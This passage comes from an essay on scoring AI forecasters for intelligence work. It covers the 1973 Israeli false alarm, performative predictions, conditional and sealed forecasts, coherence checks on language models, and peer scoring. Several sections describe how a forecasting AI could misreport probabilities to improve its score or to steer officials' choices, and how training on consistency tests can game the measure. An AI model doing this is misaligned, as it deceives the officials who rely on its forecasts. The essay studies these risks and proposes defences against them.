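The paradox may also distort the history of surprise attacks. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, lists 13 attempts to open a war by surprise in the twentieth century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and finds that all 13 succeeded. One objection is that attackers can wait if they see that the defender is ready. Gat replies that it is still astonishing that every attack that went ahead succeeded. But this is much less astonishing if attackers tend to call off an attack once they have lost surprise, because the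 list would then leave out the attacks that good warnings prevented.

Warnings are easy to score when they don't affect the event they predict. Gat notes that American intelligence announced Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine days beforehand and got the date wrong by only two days.

### The Israeli alert of 1973

In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider spying for Israel, warned the Mossad that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that Israeli military intelligence rated the probability of an attack "very low", but that the army still called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, and no attack came.

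The episode, known in Israel as the Blue-White alert, made the reputation of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a repost from The Times of Israel, insiders praised him as the one general who had stayed calm, and his superiors became reluctant to challenge him. By October 3, Egyptian and Syrian forces had massed again. Zeira's head of research reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir that the analysts had been right in May and again judged the risk of war to be low, three days before Egypt and Syria attacked.

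If someone had scored the spring forecasts, a 5% chance of war in May would have had a squared error of 0.0025, and a 60% chance an error of 0.36. But whether 5% was the better judgment depends on why no attack came, and there are at least four explanations.

| Why there was no attack in May | Did Egypt intend to attack then? | Did Israel's measures prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's preparations deterred it | Yes | Yes |
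| Syria asked Egypt to wait | Yes | No |
| The Soviet Union applied pressure | Yes | No |
| No attack was imminent | No | No |

The first explanation was long the common view in Israel and the West. The Times of Israel article gives the second, that Syria's president, Hafez Assad, wanted a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. On this account, Zeira had been right for the wrong reasons. JNS's *Golda Meir the civilian who exposed Israel's lack of preparedness* gives the third, and adds that the apparent success of the spring forecast encouraged analysts to dismiss the signs of war in September as more false alarms.

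*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), a journal article, argues for the fourth. It draws on minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings, and concludes that neither body thought war was imminent that spring. It attributes the reserve call-up, part of the best-known example of an expensive false alarm, to an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

The minutes are strong evidence of what Israeli leaders believed. For Egypt's plans, The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) relies on memoirs, which are weaker evidence. It reports that on April 19 the Israeli chief of staff asked what measures would deter the enemy from launching a war. He may have been thinking of a war later in the year, since the article says the government told the army to prepare for one at the end of the summer.

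A false alarm can leave a country safer or in more danger. Gat writes that the Blue-White alert moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp further forward, and that this helped to save the Golan Heights in October. But Brookings reports that much of Egypt's artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the Suez Canal when its exercise ended in May.

Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded that a vulnerable state should mobilise when in doubt, despite the cost, and should develop elaborate criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. The record of 1973 would be a poor source for such criteria, because the spring alarm is recorded as false whichever of the four explanations is right. Without the minutes of those meetings, historians would have little chance of distinguishing the role of the alert from that of the parade. An agency can make its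 own record more useful by noting, beside each forecast, who read it, what they did and why.

### Why proper scoring rules fail

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecast doesn't change the true probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which stated that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event. When this assumption fails, a forecaster can sometimes improve its expected score by reporting a probability it knows to be false.

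Suppose that a government responds to warnings by degrees, preparing more thoroughly the higher the forecast. If the forecaster announces $p$, the true chance of an attack becomes

$$q = 0.6 - 0.5p$$

An announcement of 60% cuts the true chance to 30%. An announcement of 40% leaves it at exactly 40%, so this is the one forecast that remains correct after officials have acted on it. Mathematicians call it a fixed point. But the expected Brier score is

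$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.6 - 1.7p + 2p^2$$

which is lowest at $p$ = 42.5%, where the true chance is 38.75%. The forecaster expects 0.23875 for that answer and 0.24 for the honest one.

The dishonest answer scores better because it makes the event slightly easier to predict. Raising the forecast above 40% pushes the true chance further below 50%, and events are easier to predict the further their chances are from 50%. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, so at first it is too small to cancel this gain. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, 40% is performatively stable, meaning that no other answer would score better given the outcomes that 40% produces. The answer that scores best once its effect on the outcomes is included, 42.5%, is called performatively optimal.

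Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where a forecast affects the event it predicts and the only honest answer does not get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the answer with the best expected score almost never matches the true probability, unless it is 0% or 100%.

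They also calculate how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring answer and the true probability is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the answer's distance from 50%. In the example, each percentage point of forecast moves the true chance by half a point, and 42.5% is 7.5 points from 50%, so the limit is 3.75 points, which is exactly the gap in this case. With the same influence, a best-scoring answer of 90% could be wrong by up to 20 points.

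Oesterheld and colleagues simulated random, artificial cases with five possible outcomes and found an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the stated and true sets of probabilities. Their simulations of yes-or-no questions covered only self-fulfilling forecasts, so they don't show how far off a self-defeating warning would typically be.

A different scoring rule can help, but not by much in practice. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule for yes-or-no questions that makes the error as small as the evaluator likes. The rule penalises some errors enormously more than others, so a model trained on it might become good at probabilities near two-thirds and poor at those near one-half. With three or more outcomes, such as no attack, a raid or an invasion, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring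 Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes simpler rules that discourage manipulation, in a narrower model that includes audits.

Self-fulfilling forecasts create a different danger. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that each would match the probability of a run once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, under which the bank would probably survive. Warnings of war can also be self-fulfilling. Gat notes that on the day of the 1973 attack, Israel held back its tanks because it feared Egypt would take their movement as preparation for an Israeli attack.

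This does not mean that current AI forecasters manipulate their users. Training on past events does not reward a model for influencing them, because it cannot have done so. The incentive appears if a developer then trains the model on the results of forecasts that officials have read. Suppose that the government in the first example mobilises only if the forecast is 55% or above. The whole-number forecast with the best expected score, about 0.24, is then 54%. At that forecast the government does not mobilise, so the chance of an attack stays at 60%. Training could push a model towards such forecasts without anyone intending it.

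Developers can avoid this incentive by treating the outcomes of the last round as fixed when they adjust the next forecast. In the gradual example, a forecast of 60% produces attacks 30% of the time, so the next forecast is 30%. The forecasts after that are 45% and 37.5%, and they keep getting closer to 40%, the forecast that matches how often attacks then happen. The method needs many similar crises, and it fails if the government responds all at once, because the forecast then keeps alternating between 60% and 15%.

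### A forecast for each option

An agency can avoid much of the confusion by asking for a conditional forecast for each option. For example, the AI forecaster might put the chance of an attack at 60% if the government does nothing and 15% if it mobilises. The forecaster no longer has to predict how officials will react, and officials can see how much mobilising is expected to reduce the risk.

If the government mobilises in a hundred similar crises, the agency can check the 15% forecast for what happens after mobilising quite well. But it cannot score the 60% forecast for not mobilising, which was the reason the government mobilised.

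Even well-calibrated conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose a government mobilises in every grave crisis and never in a minor one. The chance of attack is 15% in a grave crisis, even after the government mobilises, and 2% in a minor one. Before anyone knows which kind of crisis is coming, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would put the chance of attack at 15% if the government mobilises and 2% if it doesn't. An official could easily conclude that mobilising causes attacks, but the forecasts differ because the government mobilises only in grave crises.

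Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same problem with mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when an epidemic is severe. They recommend asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else equal. That is a better question, but no one can observe what would have happened under the option not taken, so they score forecasters' answers against those of other forecasters.

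A decision market uses conditional forecasts to choose between options. Traders bet on what will happen under each option, the organiser chooses one after seeing the prices, and bets on the rejected options are void. This gives traders, or an AI forecaster scored in the same way, a reason to lie about the option they want rejected. Suppose an attack is 95% likely without sanctions and 40% likely with them. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the government imposes sanctions and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24. If it instead claims that an attack is 99% likely even with sanctions, officials will probably see no point in imposing them. The false forecast is then never scored, and the forecaster expects a score of about 0.05 for its honest 95% forecast.

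Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2014) to remove this incentive by making the choice partly random. If the organiser picked the less attractive option 5% of the time and multiplied the resulting scores by 20, the forecaster would no longer gain by lying about that option. No cabinet will decide at random whether to mobilise, but an agency might randomise small, reversible choices that it makes often, such as which of two methods to use for translating intercepts.

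Ordinary prediction markets, where traders don't forecast the results of different policy options, are less vulnerable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight, the market settles close to a self-consistent forecast, because nobody gains much by trying to influence events. A single AI forecaster that a whole government consults has far more weight, so it could gain more by influencing them.

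Conditional forecasts take so little effort that an agency can request them routinely. Their scores are most informative where governments have made different choices in similar situations for reasons unrelated to the danger. In 1973, a parade would have been such a reason for a call-up.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

An agency can also hide a forecast from everyone who might act on it. A computer stores the AI's forecast with the date, and an adjudicator opens it after the deadline. The sealed forecast cannot affect the event, so the Brier score is proper again.

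A sealed forecast predicts what will actually happen, including how the government responds to its other sources. If the event has a 15% chance with mobilisation and a 60% chance without it, and there is an 80% chance that human analysts persuade the government to mobilise, the correct sealed forecast is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% = 24%. A good record on such forecasts is evidence of skill, but it does not confirm the 60% figure that officials would need when deciding what to do.

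Sealing forecasts works best during a trial period, before an agency adopts the system, since officials would not have seen the forecasts anyway. It becomes hard to defend once the system has shown promise, because any responsible officer would want to see a forecast that put the chance of an attack at 80%. The agency could agree to open every forecast above a threshold such as 30%, but officials might then act on those forecasts and change the outcomes, so only forecasts at or below the threshold could be tested without that interference.

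*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention in the statistical sense, like a medical treatment. With randomised disclosure, the agency seals a random selection of forecasts and shows officials the rest. It can then compare outcomes between the two groups to estimate how much disclosure changes events.

The lottery can also give the forecaster an incentive to answer honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues note earlier proposals for AI systems that predict only worlds they cannot influence. An agency could come close to this by scoring only the sealed forecasts. The forecaster gets no advance information about which answers officials will see, so it scores best by always giving the chance of an attack if nobody reads its answer. If officials have no other source of warning, that chance is the 60% they need.

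Sealing forecasts of serious threats would do unacceptable harm. Suppose that disclosing a forecast always leads to mobilisation and sealing it never does, and that the chance of attack is 15% with mobilisation and 60% without it. By the usual approximation, an agency would need about 17 crises in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Sealing the forecasts in 17 crises would lead to about eight more attacks than disclosing them.

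Choosing at random which warnings to act on is easier to justify when an agency can't act on all of them. If a cyber-security team has time to investigate only half of the alerts that an AI forecaster rates as equally urgent, it can pick that half at random without investigating fewer alerts. It could then compare outcomes in the two groups, provided it later learns them equally well in both.

### Replaying history

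IARPA tried to make both options scorable. Its *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme on counterfactual forecasts, which are statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. Agencies make these forecasts whenever they review a failure. For example, reviewers might say that analysts would have foreseen a coup if they had double-checked their assumptions. Normally nobody can check such a claim.

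Nobody can rerun real history, so IARPA tested the programme's methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. An evaluator can run a simulated crisis many times from the same moment, with and without mobilisation. After 200 runs without mobilisation, the evaluator would know the true chance of an attack to within about seven percentage points, and could check a forecast of 60% against it.

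IARPA credits FOCUS with helping analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement was or whether it carried over to real crises. It may not have, because the designers of a simulation decide how the simulated enemy responds to mobilisation, and how a real enemy would respond is often what an agency is least sure about.

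An agency that already runs computerised war games could test an AI forecaster now by rerunning simulated crises with different decisions, without withholding a warning from anyone. Good results would be weak evidence that the system could forecast real wars, but bad results could reveal errors. For example, a system might treat mobilisation as a cause of war only because the two often occur together. Rerunning the same crises without mobilisation would expose this error.

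## Testing forecasts against one another for consistency

The methods described so far all compare forecasts with outcomes, even if the outcomes come from an archive or a simulation. An agency can also test an AI forecaster before the outcome is known, by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. If the forecaster gives a 60% chance that a government will fall this year and a 60% chance that it will survive, at least one answer is wrong.

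A set of forecasts is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Testing for coherence works as well for forecasts of secret decisions and rare wars as for forecasts of share prices, but coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

### A bet that cannot lose

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked coherence to gambling. Each stated probability is treated as the price at which the forecaster must buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns a 51% chance to a statement being true and a 51% chance to it being false. That person would pay $1.02 for both tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, and so would lose two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

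De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it, meaning no combination of bets at those probabilities that guarantees a loss. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to evaluate language models. Because the theorem holds in both directions, if a search for the best Dutch book finds none, no other coherence test of the same answers will find a violation.

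In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested forecasts of share returns, measured in standard deviations, for consistency. In one especially incoherent case, the model gave a 40.00% chance that the next day's return would be between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance that it would be between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance that it would be between −1 and 1. The last range combines the first two, so its probability should have been their sum, 78.33%.

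A trader could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one, for a guaranteed profit of

$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.011$$

If the return lands in the wide range, one of the narrow tickets pays the trader exactly what the trader owes on the wide one. If it lands outside, no ticket pays. The trader keeps about 1.1 cents either way. Nobody really trades at these prices, but the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which Andrews and Sarkar call the arbitrage profit, is a convenient measure of incoherence. For any set of questions, a computer can find it by solving

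$$\max_{b}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ is the number of tickets bought on it (negative if sold), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if not.

Andrews and Sarkar show that the arbitrage profit also has a meaning more useful to an official. It equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the example, it is enough to raise both narrow forecasts by 1.1 percentage points and lower the wide one by 1.1. Because the true probabilities must be coherent, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong by at least 1.1 points. The test doesn't show which one, and an arbitrage profit of zero puts no limit on how wrong the forecasts might be.

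Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate than they could be. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score in every possible outcome. This holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, and no such replacement exists for a set that is already coherent. The improvement can be tiny. In the share example, adjusting the forecasts lowers the total squared error by only about 0.0004.

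### Ten checks for language models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first broad test of this kind for AI forecasters. It grew out of a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, who found that GPT-4 contradicted itself on simple forecasting questions. For the 2024 paper, the team took 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news articles, and had a language model write logically related versions. Forecasters built on eight models from 2024 then answered each question separately.

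All the original questions had known outcomes, so the researchers could check whether the forecasters that contradicted themselves most also had the worst Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean inconsistency and Brier scores were perfectly related, and a correlation of 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation with Brier score, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
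|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
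| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best, perhaps because they are hard to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks but fails the conditional check. If it gives one event a 50% chance, and a second event a 50% chance given the first, it should give a 25% chance to both happening, but it answers 50%.

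Conditional checks could also help with forecasts about options that a government didn't take, which nobody can score. In the earlier example of a sealed forecast, the chance of an attack was 15% with mobilisation and 60% without it, and the chance of mobilisation was 80%. Together, these figures implied a 24% chance of an attack overall. A forecaster that gave the same three figures but put the overall chance at 40% would have made a mistake somewhere, possibly in the 60% figure, which no outcome can test if mobilisation goes ahead.

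The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so almost any test of general ability would show some correlation with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues checked this with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. Error rates on its college-level questions correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks together. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random noise, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

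The negation check shows that these results may not hold in a new field. Forecasters that failed it more badly were less accurate on the site questions but, if anything, more accurate on the news questions. Both sets were public questions that resolved in the same summer, and an agency's questions would differ from either set far more than the two differ from each other.

### Coherence and accuracy in newer models

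Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including several released in 2026, on 100 cases, each one share on one day. For each case, they asked the model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, asking each question in a separate session so that the model could not see its other answers. They collected 365,100 forecasts, including those from all the variations described below.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of about 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, which means that for a typical share, at least one of its 14 probabilities had to be wrong by about 20 percentage points. The ranking by coherence closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

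That correlation is high, but the models differed little in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in coherence went with a difference of less than 0.02 in Brier score. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training. A model that had memorised them would be accurate and perfectly coherent, which would strengthen the correlation without showing any forecasting skill. However, with Brier scores near 0.2, no model can have memorised very many of the outcomes.

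Coherence separated the models more sharply than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. An agency with few known outcomes could therefore use coherence to rule out the worst candidates quickly, but using it to choose between two good ones would be rash.

The way a question is put also affects how coherent the forecasts are. Andrews and Sarkar repeated the test on GPT-OSS-120B after adding a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes, including one about having had coffee and one about a phone battery at 70%, made the model's forecasts significantly less coherent. The most harmful were a non-expert's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a remark about feeling optimistic. At most, irrelevant details raised the arbitrage profit roughly tenfold, which for this model is still only about two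 percentage points. But this was the most coherent of the 15 models, and nobody has published the same experiment on the others.

Requests in a headquarters often arrive with remarks such as a commander's hunch or a minister's anxiety. An agency should test whether a remark affects the forecast by asking the same question with and without it. Measuring arbitrage profit on only one version can miss the effect. Suppose a hunch moves the forecast of an attack from 30% to 50%, and the forecast of no attack from 70% to 50%. The two forecasts add up to 100% both with and without the hunch, so the agency can detect the change only by comparing the two versions. Andrews recommends including several wordings of each question in the same test, so that any disagreement between them counts as a violation.

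Relevant information can also make forecasts less coherent. Naming the company had a small effect, and adding a news headline had a large one. Randomness wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five attempts. The incoherence almost vanished when the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt. A test that presents related questions together will therefore overstate how coherent the forecasts will be if analysts later ask the questions one at a time.

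Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the profit for next-day forecasts. None of these longer-range forecasts could be tested for accuracy before 2027. The result concerns only share returns, and the researchers caution that it may not carry over to other subjects.

### Removing contradictions without adding errors

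Adjusting conflicting forecasts until they agree can make one of them less accurate, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) show in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest adjustment that makes these consistent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the adjustment makes it worse. The total squared error still falls, as Predd and colleagues' theorem would suggest, but that doesn't help someone who needed only the first forecast.

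Yuan and colleagues tried to do better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. For each question on ForecastBench, a language model wrote related ones, such as the opposite event or the same event with a higher threshold. GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast each one separately and explained its answers. A smaller model then read the whole group, which averaged about seven questions, and revised the probabilities. The researchers had trained this smaller model to score well on known outcomes, avoid contradictions and stay close to the original forecasts.

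On 1,587 test questions, the method improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced three measures of inconsistency by between 82% and 90%. The researchers also tested simpler alternatives and versions of their method with parts removed. In the table, negative figures are improvements. "Sum violations" are groups of forecasts that should add up to 100% but don't, and "order violations" occur when a broader event gets a lower probability than a narrower one.

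| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without training on consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest repair | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts agree | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

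In the last row, GPT-5.1 received the questions, its own forecasts and the consistency rules, and rewrote the forecasts in one go. This removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees only that some coherent set has a better total score than the original. An official who saw only the consistency results would have preferred this version to the full method.

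Without training on consistency, the method was about as accurate as the full version but left far more contradictions. Without the written reasoning, it removed nearly as many contradictions as the full version but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The improvement in accuracy seems to have come mainly from rereading the evidence, and very little from making the numbers agree.

Much of the original inconsistency was probably noise. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error on opposite events by 76%, presumably because separate web searches find different material, as they did in Murphy's system. Averaging helped Andrews and Sarkar only modestly, since their model had no search tool and nearly always gave the same answer. An agency that finds contradictions should rerun the questions and average the answers before drawing conclusions. The system needs more runs if averaging removes the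 contradictions, but if they remain, the model is probably treating related questions differently in a systematic way.

### When developers train on the test

A consistency test is most informative about a system not trained to pass it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that put several related questions to GPT-4o mini and adjusted the answers to remove the arbitrage profit. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. They warn that training a model on consistency could improve its score on the measure without improving its forecasts.

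A forecaster can easily pass consistency checks without being accurate. A model could answer 50% to everything, or a program could forecast an event and subtract that probability from 100% to get the probability that the event won't happen. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models for self-consistency, but accepts that such training generally needs real data as well to rule out these trivial solutions. Developers lack real data for many classified questions.

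An improvement in consistency is better evidence when the model wasn't trained for it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, without rewarding consistency. They then ran the ten checks on a set of questions that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028. The training made the model more accurate but only slightly more consistent. According to the detailed results, the average arbitrage profit fell by 15% and the noise-adjusted measure by 4%. (The main text gives much larger improvements, of 44% and 19%, which the detailed results don't support.) The model got worse on the negation check, where arbitrage profit rose by 46%.

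People can also learn coherence quickly. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts how to organise the information in probability problems, and their answers became more coherent immediately afterwards. This improvement is useful, but it does not show that the analysts became better at predicting events such as coups.

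To keep the test useful, an agency could write its own checks, hide them from the developer and include relationships that the training didn't cover. Andrews suggests having a second model invent new problems in response to the forecaster's earlier answers. If a system does almost perfectly on checks involving opposite events and deadlines but poorly on those involving conditional forecasts, the developer has probably trained it on the easy checks.

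### A family of missile-test questions

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a country will test a new long-range missile. It asks an AI forecaster four questions in separate sessions on the same day, providing the same classified files each time. The forecaster gives a 20% chance of a test within 30 days, 35% within 60 days and 30% within 90 days. It also gives a 60% chance of no test within 90 days.

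These forecasts are inconsistent in two ways. The 90-day forecast is lower than the 60-day one, even though any test within 60 days is also a test within 90. The probabilities of a test and of no test within 90 days also add up to only 90%, when they should total 100%. A trader could buy half a ticket on each outcome for 45 cents in total and be certain of receiving 50. The arbitrage profit is 0.05, so at least one of these two forecasts is wrong by at least five percentage points.

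The smallest repair gives 20%, 35% and 35% for the three deadlines and 65% for no test. These figures are coherent, but they imply that the first test cannot come between day 61 and day 90. Unless the analysts know of a reason for that, such as a treaty that takes effect on day 61, the repaired forecasts are still wrong. No consistency check on these four questions will detect the error.

| Failure | Example | Would the tests catch it? |
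|---|---|---|
| A later deadline gets a lower probability | 35% within 60 days, 30% within 90 | Yes |
| Opposite events don't add up to 100% | 30% for a test, 60% for no test | Yes |
| The wording changes the answer | 35% for "within 60 days", 45% for the same deadline given as a date | Yes, if the agency asks both ways |
| An irrelevant remark changes the answer | 35% normally, 50% after a general mentions a hunch | Yes, if the agency asks with and without it |
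| Every forecast is too low | 2%, 4% and 6%, with 94% for no test, when the true chances are 20%, 35%, 50% and 50% | No |
| The forecaster can't tell countries apart | 20%, 35%, 50% and 50% for every country with missiles | No |
| An adversary has planted a false report | 70%, 80% and 85%, with 15% for no test | No |

The failures in the last three rows are errors of calibration, discrimination and evidence, and each could lead to a disastrous decision. A consistency test would give a perfect score to the forecaster that is always too low and would fail the one in the original example, whose forecasts are much closer to the truth. Andrews points out more generally that a model can be coherent but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated on many events but incoherent.

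The tests can also raise false alarms if the questions are not as closely related as they seem. Two questions about a missile launch may rightly get different forecasts if only one of them counts a missile that explodes on the launch pad. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to screen their related questions, then checked 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no errors. An agency would need to check its own questions with similar care, especially where its analysts use words such as "test" or "launch" loosely.

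As new reports arrive, the agency can compare each forecast with earlier ones on the same question. A forecaster that uses evidence well should not revise its forecasts in a predictable direction, because if it expects to be at 50% next week, it should be at 50% now. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by fitting a line, across many questions, that predicts the change in each forecast from its starting value. If high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the slope is positive, which suggests that the model is treating new evidence as support for its earlier forecast.

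For the missile questions, the agency would need only a dated log of the forecasts, which it should be keeping anyway. But a bad forecaster can pass this test too. One that stayed at 35% from the first day, whatever later reports showed, would have a slope of exactly zero, even if those reports included satellite pictures of a missile on its launcher.

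## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

Peer scoring measures a forecast against other forecasts of the same event. For example, if a missile were on its launcher, a forecaster that still gave a 35% chance of a launch would stand out beside one that had moved to 80%, and peer scoring would turn that difference into a score. Because the method doesn't require a known outcome, an agency can use it on secret decisions, distant events and options that no government chose.

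The simplest version puts the panel's average forecast where the Brier score has the outcome. If the average is 40%, a forecast of 50% scores 0.01 and one of 90% scores 0.25. Suppose the forecaster's answer $f$ misses the true probability by $e_f$, and the panel's average $r$ misses it by $e_r$. Then

$$(f-r)^2 = (e_f-e_r)^2$$

If the panel is almost right, the squared difference between its forecast and the forecaster's is close to the forecaster's own squared error. If the panel makes large errors unrelated to the forecasters' errors, everyone's score worsens by about the same amount, and the ranking stays about the same over many questions. But any error that a forecaster shares with the panel cancels out and doesn't affect the score.

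### Truth serums and stand-in outcomes

Scoring forecasters only on how well they agree with each other discourages them from reporting what only they know. An analyst who has seen the only report of a secret arms deal would score best by ignoring it, because the rest of the panel hasn't read it. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to correct this. As Atanasov and Himmelstein explain in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), people give their own answer and also estimate how everyone else will answer. The method then favours whichever answer is more popular than people expected.

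Suppose 35% of analysts say that a state has a hidden enrichment plant, but on average they expected only 15% to say so. "Yes" is a minority answer but a surprisingly popular one, perhaps because some analysts have evidence they know their colleagues lack. The method does well on questions where the obvious answer is wrong. But it could give the wrong answer here, because the same pattern would appear if a third of the analysts had believed an obscure rumour.

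Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu and Chen (2018) introduced in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use a fallible stand-in for the outcome and correct for its known errors. Say that an informant reports whether a cabinet approved each of a series of covert operations. The informant says "yes" for 90% of the approved operations, but also for 20% of the rejected ones. A forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 if the cabinet approved and 0.49 if it didn't. The surrogate scores are

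$$\text{informant says yes: } \frac{0.8 \times 0.09 - 0.1 \times 0.49}{1 - 0.1 - 0.2} \approx 0.033$$

$$\text{informant says no: } \frac{0.9 \times 0.49 - 0.2 \times 0.09}{1 - 0.1 - 0.2} \approx 0.604$$

If the cabinet approved, the forecaster scores 0.033 nine times in ten and 0.604 once in ten, for an average of 0.09. If it didn't, the average is 0.49. Over many questions, the average surrogate score therefore approaches the real average Brier score, even though nobody learns the outcomes.

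These rules require knowing the informant's error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applied the rules to forecasts about scientific claims, calls this the remaining challenge. Liu and Chen use another forecaster's answer as the stand-in and estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement among forecasters. This works only if forecasters' mistakes are independent of one another given the true outcome, and each forecaster makes mistakes at a steady rate across questions. The scorer also needs to know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common outcome overall.

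Liu and Chen's scores came close to human forecasters' real Brier scores in a large forecasting competition. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used peer scores to weight forecasters who had no track record, which made the combined forecasts more accurate across 14 collections of human forecasts.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that never needs an outcome. It works as follows:

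1. The first forecaster sees a starting probability, combines it with some private information, and states a new probability.
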